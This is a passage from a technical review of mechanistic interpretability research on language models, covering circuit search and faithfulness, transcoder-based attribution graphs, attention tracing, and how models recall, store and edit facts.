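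The scoring method also makes it easier for a subgraph to pass. A subgraph counts as accurate if it scores "Mary" above "John" by any margin, whatever it predicts for other words. Chen and colleagues come closest to answering this objection when they report that other search methods also find varying circuits, including when those methods use corrupted activations instead of zeros. The table gives their results for indirect object identification.

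| Search | Replacement for cut edges | What the circuit has to match | Average edges | Edges found in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | Zero | Right name | 987 | 20 (2%) |
| DiscoGP with penalty | Zero | Right name | 929 | 11 (1%) |
| Edge pruning | Corrupted | Right name | 320 | 35 (11%) |
| Edge pruning | Corrupted | All output probabilities | 499 | 226 (45%) |
| ACDC | Zero | All output probabilities | 2,195 | 302 (14%) |
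| ACDC | Corrupted | All output probabilities | 353 | 174 (49%) |

The runs differed in their random starting points or, for ACDC, in the order in which it tested the heads. None of the methods returns a single fixed circuit, so the reply has some merit. But edge pruning's runs agree about four times as much when they have to match all the output probabilities, and ACDC's agreement rises by a similar factor when corrupted activations replace zeros. Much of the apparent variety therefore comes from the looser conditions. For edge pruning, Chen and colleagues suggest instead that matching every probability forces the search to keep edges that serve general language prediction rather than the task, which would make the runs look more alike than they are in the edges that perform the task. Both effects could contribute.

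They also argue mathematically that a model has so many possible subgraphs that, if the effects of individual edges simply add up, some very different subgraphs must have nearly the same total effect. The proof assumes rather than shows that these subgraphs also match the full model.

A more direct test would run the whole model and change only the information passing along one subgraph's edges, for example by swapping the names. If the model relies on that subgraph, its answer should change as predicted. Repeating the test on the second subgraph would show whether the model uses both.

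### One circuit from two tasks

The choice of prompts can also create the opposite problem, where a single circuit contains several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mix of prompts, half of them additions and half questions about which object is in which box. The table shows faithfulness, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
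|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The edges of the circuit from the mixture suggest that it is not a shared mechanism, although it looks like one if faithfulness is the only test. Of these edges, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the boxes circuit, and 2 per cent in neither.

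Even a single task may include variants that rely on different circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the kind of name, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs of variants, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. For continuing a repeated sequence, the task of the induction circuit, both circuits transferred in all nine pairs.

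A failed transfer does not prove that the model uses a different algorithm. The pairs that failed in both directions still had a median edge overlap of 45 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for those that transferred fully. For example, the circuits that Nainani and colleagues found for prompts that repeat both names use the same heads as the original circuit. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then searching for a circuit within each group. They treat the groups as untested hypotheses about separate mechanisms.

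### Whether architecture concentrates a circuit

How widely a circuit spreads may also depend on the model's design. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them. Venkatesh counted how many ablations it took to remove 80 per cent of a model's performance, choosing the most damaging one at each step. Each cell lists the smallest model first.

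| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts known to every model in the family | 135, 50, 93 | 1 or 8, 1, 1 |

The paper gives two different figures, one and eight, for the smallest Qwen model on facts. Pythia-160M could not do the random-token task at all, so its figure for that task doesn't describe a circuit.

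Venkatesh concludes that shared keys and values make circuits more concentrated, and that large models may therefore be easier to study than researchers assume. But the ablations are not equivalent, because in Qwen2.5-7B seven heads share each set of keys and values, so one ablation can disrupt all seven. In the two larger Qwen models, the most damaging ablation for both names and facts was in the first attention layer. Damage there might disrupt how the model processes any text, in which case the ablated component would be a general bottleneck for language rather than a compact circuit for one task. Ablating a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but that control doesn't rule out that possibility.

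Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods. Settling the question would require comparing models that differ only in their attention and checking whether the critical ablation leaves performance on unrelated tasks intact.

### What a claim to have found "the" circuit would have to show

A faithful subgraph supports the claim that a model contains *a* circuit for some behaviour under stated conditions. To call it *the* circuit, researchers would need to show more:

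- It reproduces the model's behaviour prompt by prompt, with an ablation that fits the question. The claim extends only to kinds of prompt on which they have tested it.
- The intact model uses it. Changing the information inside the circuit, while everything else runs normally, changes the output as the account predicts, including on prompts where it predicts a mistake.
- Searches that penalise overlap either return to the same core or find rivals that the intact model turns out not to use.
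- When part of it fails, the account predicts which components compensate and by how much.

The induction circuit in small attention-only models comes closest to meeting the conditions, because researchers can also read its matching and copying steps from the weights. There is good evidence that the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small meets the second condition, since altering the position signal reverses the model's preference as predicted, but the circuit does not fully meet the others.

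## Tracing circuits through learned features

A circuit search over attention heads and MLP layers cannot break these components into smaller parts, even though a single head or layer often does several jobs. Neurons are smaller units, but many of them respond to unrelated things because of superposition. Researchers have therefore trained extra networks to find features inside a model, and built circuits from those features.

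In 2024, Marks and colleagues traced circuits made of learned features, which they called sparse feature circuits. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features, then used gradients to estimate which features and edges mattered. Subject-verb agreement was one of their test cases. The drawback is that an autoencoder describes what the activations contain, not how an MLP layer computes them. The effect of one feature on another through an MLP layer depends on what else is active in that layer.

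A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders, and they let researchers separate the part of a connection that depends on the prompt from the part that does not.

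### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. In one example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

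**Train the transcoder.** Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token. The one for Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active.

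When the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers, the research model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match doesn't extend to other prompts, because the corrections are specific to the input.

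**Compute the edges.** With attention and normalisation frozen, features affect one another linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s^ℓ is the vector the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector the target uses to read the residual stream. J_ℓ maps the written vector to the target's position and layer through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's.

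Suppose a feature with activation 2 writes (0.6, 0.2) per unit of activation at a single layer, and one head carries this to the target's position at half strength without changing its direction. If the target reads with (1, −1), the edge weight is 2 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.4. If the target's other incoming edges have weights 0.9 and −0.2, its total input is 1.1, so it becomes active if its threshold is 1. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the output logits and the corrections (called error nodes).

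**Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute values of each node's incoming edges and scale them to sum to one. If P is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which typically leaves 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges.

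The researchers label features by reading texts that activate them, then combine similar ones into "supernodes" by hand. For example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because only the word's first letter matters here. In the simplified graph, features for "Digital" and "Analytics" activate features that promote the letters D and A in the right positions, and these activate features that promote "DAG".

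The graph describes the replacement model, so it may not match the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a supernode's activations in the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as predicted. Inhibiting the features for a word did weaken the features for its initial letter.

These tests are weaker than they look. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effects follow almost automatically from how the researchers calculated the edges, so only the indirect effects test the graph. The researchers also chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. A broader check on 20 prompts is more reassuring, with a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first. However, the replacement model and the original diverge in their responses to the same change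 over many layers.

### Greater-than, feature by feature

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Its results can be compared with the circuit Hanna and colleagues had already described, in which attention heads retrieve the start year and MLP neurons raise the probability of later years.

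Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 features per layer and drew a graph for this one prompt. For each of the ten most probable answers, the researchers took the 16 features with the strongest edges. They varied the start year to see when these features were active and which years they promoted. The table shows some of these features.

| Feature | Start years that activate it | Effect on the predicted year |
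|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | No clear pattern | Raises years above about 12, especially above 60 |
| Narrow range | 06 to 14 | Raises years from about 10 to 30, lowers later ones |
| Single year | 11 only | Raises years around 11 |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | Raises low years, lowers high ones |
| Parity | Odd years | Raises even years, lowers odd ones |
| Next digit | Mainly years ending in 1 | Raises years ending in 2 |

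As with those neurons, no single feature computes greater-than, and the model reaches the answer by adding up the features' contributions. Goodfire describes the small-number feature as seemingly incorrect for the task because it favours earlier years. But it might help by keeping the predicted war short, as Hanna and colleagues found MLP 11 does.

The earlier study described nothing like the parity feature. In ordinary text, this feature responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. The earlier study would probably have missed it because its measure depended on the total probability of all valid years, which barely changes when probability moves from odd years to even ones. An attribution graph starts from particular answers instead of this total, and the feature was the sixth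 strongest influence on the answer "20".

The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, which Hanna and colleagues had suggested the MLP layers might contain. But Goodfire selected features from a single prompt with the start year 11, which favours features that specialise in 11. The single-year feature is also less specialised in ordinary text, where it responds before many numbers below 30. Goodfire did not report ablating any of these features in GPT-2 itself, so how much the model depends on them is uncertain.

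The graph also doesn't explain why the neurons fire for the right start years, which was the main gap in the earlier account. A cross-layer transcoder could help by tracing features back to the start year, but Goodfire analysed only the features at the final position.

### How much the graphs leave out

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes and how it names the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps (Dallas to Texas, then Texas to Austin), among other behaviors. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

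The graphs are incomplete partly because of the transcoder's error, which was about 12 per cent for the largest research-model transcoder and 22 per cent for Haiku's. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so influence can't be traced back past them. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37 per cent when each layer had a separate transcoder. Unusual text is harder to trace. When someone used scrambled capitals and misspellings to ask Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

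The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature is inactive. Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To find inactive features that matter, researchers have to compare the prompt with one that activates them, such as a question about an invented person.

A graph also explains only one output on one prompt, whereas a circuit should describe a general algorithm. The transcoder's weights between features stay the same across prompts. But many of the largest weights connect features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so they probably have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the analysis to features for two-digit addition.

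Comparing graphs from different prompts is also difficult, because transcoders often split one concept into many features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features.

Splitting can also hide geometry. A model might represent a number by its position along a curve, and a transcoder would approximate that curve with many separate features. The year vectors that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 small lie in order, so Goodfire's narrow features could be pieces of one such curve. A description that uses many separate features can still be accurate, but it makes a simple mechanism look complicated.

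### Transcoders that learn a different mechanism

A transcoder can also predict an MLP layer's output correctly by computing it in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that calculates absolute values. Two neurons are enough for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On random inputs, the transcoder learned these same two features. Olah then made 5 per cent of the inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer. The original layer processes this input like any other, but the transcoder is penalised for active features, and using one special feature incurs a smaller penalty than using three general ones.

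As a possible remedy, Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the original layer responds to small changes in the input. This removed the special feature but slightly distorted some of the others. Olah describes the work as very preliminary. Matching these responses exactly may be undesirable in real models, because superposition affects the responses too.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), which first appeared as a post on the forum LessWrong in February, identifies a problem specific to the cross-layer design. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes each XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ, and the second checks that both are true. Transcoders trained separately on each layer recovered the two steps. But the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly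 without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. Writing equally strongly to four layers incurs only about twice the penalty of writing to one (√4 = 2), while activating a new feature in each layer would incur four times the penalty.

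Real models show signs of the same bias. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. In the graphs from separate transcoders, influence was spread fairly evenly across layers, but those transcoders came from a different project, so other differences in training may contribute to the contrast.

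The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation. The other graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, which work together with features specific to the licence. Steering against the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. This shows that the verb features can influence the answer in both cases, but not that the model normally relies on them. The researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct here.

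They suggest a separate penalty for each vector a feature writes. A commenter who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The problem may be hard to avoid, because skipping steps also makes cross-layer graphs easy to read. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. They acknowledge that if features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other in the original model, this merging hides how they do so.

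*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise" rather than a different kind of unit. Ameisen and colleagues got better results from transcoders than from neurons, but they expected graphs built from neurons to be useful too.

### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing attention leaves out why the model attends to a particular token, which is what the induction circuit explains. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended there.

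Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting up the attention score. If the residual streams at the query and key positions are each a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + bias and error terms

Here q_i is the activation of feature i at the query position, k_j is the activation of feature j at the key position, and f_i and f_j are the features' directions. Researchers can rank pairs of features by how much each pair adds to the score.

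In the Sally example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku predicted other common aunt names. This attention to kinds of names resembles the matching by class that Gao and Gao found in larger models, but heads also match literal tokens. After "Aunt Mary Sue", a second "Aunt Mary" leads heads to attend to the token that followed the first "Mary".

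The method also helped explain how Haiku answers multiple-choice questions. Haiku's heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct, and moving these features to another option changed the letter Haiku chose. Error nodes still obscured much of how the model decides which answer is correct, a step that the Chinchilla circuit also leaves unexplained.

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and found attention heads that respond when a colour fits the object and others that respond when it does not. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one given. Replacing yellow with red in the features the heads use as queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

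These gains come with drawbacks. Information can take a vast number of routes through attention heads between distant layers, so Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to autoencoders at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, but effects through MLP layers are no longer linear. The feature pairs also explain a head's score for one position, but how much the head attends to that position depends on how its score compares with the scores for all the others.

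The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces the attention layers as well. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a large set of simpler heads to imitate each attention layer, with only a few active at a time. Each head moves information along a single direction, and some are cleaner versions of known types, including induction and successor heads. OpenMOSS combines these heads with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, so that attention has its own nodes in the graph.

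### Open models that researchers can trace

Researchers outside Anthropic can now draw these graphs for several open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) identifies the free program circuit-tracer as the standard implementation. The website Neuronpedia lets visitors generate graphs online and published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training new cross-layer transcoders.

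| Model | Parts replaced by learned units | Work that traces it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | MLP layers | Goodfire, *CLT-Forge* |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MLP layers | *CLT-Forge* |
| Gemma 2 2B | MLP layers | *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* |
| Qwen3 1.7B | MLP and attention layers | OpenMOSS, through Neuronpedia |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | MLP layers | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* |

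Most of these models are small, probably in part because training a transcoder takes a lot of computation. CLT-Forge trained one for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors, or 136 processor-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 processor-hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for the 9-billion-parameter version, whose transcoder would have more features and train on more text.

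## How models recall facts

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", a language model needs a fact that isn't in the prompt. Training must have stored that fact in the weights, and the model has to retrieve it when the name appears. Researchers have a fairly good outline of how the answer gets from the name to the end of the prompt, but they know much less about how the weights store the fact.

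### Tracing a fact to the subject's name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an attribute (Seattle). They used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to look for the point where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves the attribute.

1. Run the prompt normally and save all the internal states.
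2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but restore one state (the residual stream at one token after one layer) to its saved value. The rise in the right answer's probability is that state's indirect effect.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a Space Needle example in which the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 per cent. If restoring one state raised it to 40 per cent (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 39.9 percentage points.

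Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. States just before the prediction also mattered, as expected. The effect at the subject was more surprising, because "Needle" comes before the words that specify which fact to recall.

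MLP layers seem to contribute more than attention layers to factual recall at the last subject token. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's probability, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored early states while holding the MLP layers at that token to their noisy outputs. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, so those states must act through the MLPs. Holding the attention layers to their noisy outputs instead did not produce this pattern.

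"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesises that the middle MLP layers work as a memory that takes the subject's name as input and outputs its known properties, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once (ten in the Space Needle example), so a peak at layer 15 marks a range of layers rather than that layer alone.

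### From the name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the information moves through GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model got right. They stopped the final position from attending to chosen tokens in a range of neighbouring layers and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

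Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, and did the most damage in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to collect the relation first and the subject afterwards. Together with some further tests, this led to a three-step account:

1. Early MLP layers enrich the state at the last subject token with many facts about the subject.
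2. Information about the relation reaches the final position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject.

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the state at the last subject token into vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". The share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

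For the third step, extraction, they checked whether the token that an attention layer promoted most at the final position was the model's eventual answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the facts in GPT-2 XL. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the figure to 30.2 per cent, and blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it to 31.5 per cent, so extraction depends on both. It also depends on the enrichment, since it fell by up to half when the heads received the subject's state from an early layer.

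Some attention heads also appear to store facts. In 30.2 per cent of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, at least one head's OV matrix mapped a token of the subject's name to the answer. This partly conflicts with the idea that the MLP layers store the facts and attention only moves them. The test may undercount such heads, because it used raw token embeddings instead of the enriched states that the heads normally receive.

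### Partial answers that add up

The third step sounds like a precise query that returns a single attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found something less tidy in Pythia-2.8B. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of contribution add up at the final position:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
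- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, almost regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers promote many countries without favouring the right one.

Subject heads often promote irrelevant answers. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promotes "basketball". This does little harm as long as the other contributions promote different answers. The table uses invented logits to show how the contributions could add up.

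| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The subject heads do not distinguish Italy from Rome, and the relation heads do not distinguish it from Spain. Italy's total logit is 3 higher than Spain's, which makes Italy about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20).

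The example also shows that a search using logit difference can miss components that raise both answers equally. The relation heads add 1.5 to both "Italy" and "Spain", so they contribute 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 to the difference. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the Mary-and-John circuit has the same gap, since it doesn't explain why the model produces a name at all.

Their account may also help explain the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". The route they describe runs from an enriched A to B, so strengthening it doesn't help the model look up A from B. They call this evidence indirect, and the whole study rests on a small, handwritten set of facts. Preliminary results also suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

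### The lookup that nobody has explained

None of this explains how the early MLP layers get from a name to its attributes. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised picture in which attention copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". One MLP neuron fires only when both are present, and its output weights write "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" into the residual stream.

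*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) studied factual recall in Pythia-2.8B through a narrow task, recalling which of three sports (baseball, basketball or American football) each of 1,500 athletes plays. It isolated five MLP layers that turn the tokens of a name into a state from which the sport can be read linearly. On a filtered set of athletes, this extracted part of the model was 86 per cent accurate.

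The researchers could not trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer. Cutting the connections between the five layers breaks the lookup, so the layers build on one another's output rather than each doing the same lookup in parallel. But the researchers found no intermediate results that a person could interpret. The first layers might scramble each name into an arbitrary code, like a hash in computing, which the later layers then look up. In that case there might be no meaningful intermediate steps to find. Toy models that memorised arbitrary labels for pairs of integers were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers controlled all the data.

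This may be because nothing in the words "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball, so the model cannot use a general rule and has to memorise each case. Training also strongly favours packing many facts into the same neurons. Nanda and colleagues guess that these layers are a lookup table with little further structure to explain, though they cannot rule it out. They recommend treating the layers as a black box that turns a name into a useful representation, much as the embedding table does for a single token, and studying what later layers do with that representation. They expect this to work for simple recall about a named entity, but not necessarily for questions that chain several facts together.

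Nearly two years later, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They constructed MLPs that store a chosen set of facts. This shows one way an MLP can store facts, but a trained model may do it differently.

### Editing a fact does not show where it was stored

Meng and colleagues had tested their own hypothesis by trying to rewrite facts. If an MLP layer is a memory, it should be possible to change one entry, so that GPT-2 XL places the Space Needle in Paris. Their editing method, ROME, changes only the layer's second weight matrix, W. The pattern of neuron activations for "Space Needle" acts as a key k, and Wk is the value that the layer returns. The researchers find a new value v that makes the model answer "Paris", then replace W with

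W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C measures how keys usually vary across text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and the formula changes the other entries as little as possible.

On a standard benchmark, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6 per cent, so this result is weak evidence for the memory hypothesis. A harder set of invented facts provided better evidence. On that set, ROME's edits carried over to other wordings and left facts about other subjects mostly intact, while the competing methods did not do both.

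Hase and colleagues then found that causal tracing does not identify the best layer to edit. Editing layers far from the traced location can still change a fact. *Factual Association*, a Bau Lab teaching page on this research, adds that localised edits can be incomplete or have unintended effects.

One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. All the MLP layers write to the same residual stream, so a strong enough push towards "Paris" in one layer can outweigh "Seattle" from another. Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ROME may only insert such a "loud" fact. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores a fact. The mismatch means that causal tracing is not a reliable way to choose which layer to edit, but it doesn't refute tracing as a measure of where restored information helps the model.

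### Differences between model families

The studies above used GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 17 models, including Llama, Qwen and distilled DeepSeek models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama, the effects measured by causal tracing peaked in early MLP layers at the last subject token, as in earlier studies. In Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek models built on it, early attention layers at that token also had large effects. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models recall facts more through attention than through MLP layers.

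Their second experiment suggests the opposite. They restored a state, as in causal tracing, but kept the output of the most influential attention or MLP layer at its noisy value. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention layer kept noisy | MLP layer kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
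| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a severed attention layer, so they switched off five consecutive layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top tokens were related to the subject. Switching off Qwen's early attention layers now caused a large drop in this count.

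That drop shows that early attention matters, but not that it stores the facts. A model has to combine the tokens of a name before it can look the name up, and it uses attention to do this. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to ROME, found a similar early attention effect in GPT-J and attributed it to recognising the name, because a further test suggested that attention was not important to the recall itself. Choe and colleagues partly answer this objection with a test on 100 facts whose subjects are single tokens, so there is nothing to combine. Qwen still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models.

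The pattern doesn't exactly follow model family either. Llama 3.2 3B lost more from switching off early attention layers, GPT-2 Large showed early attention effects under causal tracing, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared MLP size, number of heads, vocabulary size and type of attention, but none explained the difference. Shared keys and values, which Venkatesh linked to more concentrated circuits, cannot be the whole cause because the Llama models have them too.

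### Facts stored in the shape of the embeddings

A model might also keep facts in its embeddings instead of a large lookup table. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer can do this. Each subject's embedding has one block per relation, and that block encodes the answer. The Space Needle's embedding would have "Seattle" in the block for cities and "Washington" in the block for states. The MLP selects the block for the requested relation and stores no facts itself.

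For N subjects and R relations, the embeddings need

d = 6R log N + 1

dimensions. Going from a thousand subjects to a million therefore only about doubles d. The storage isn't free, because the embedding table has a row for every subject, and the total number of parameters is similar to that of a model with a large MLP.

Small transformers do learn something like this. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a one-layer model memorised every fact with 128 dimensions, but needed 512 when its embeddings were random and frozen. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained model, drew a new set of random facts and wrote them into the subject embeddings. The MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions without retraining, which it could hardly do if it had stored the original facts itself.

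When the embeddings were too small, the models also made the kind of error the theory predicts. Between 78 and 84 per cent of their wrong answers were true attributes of the subject, but for the wrong relation.

The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, linear probes could often read a subject's attributes from the state at the last token of its name. On facts the models knew from a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the right answer first 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer.

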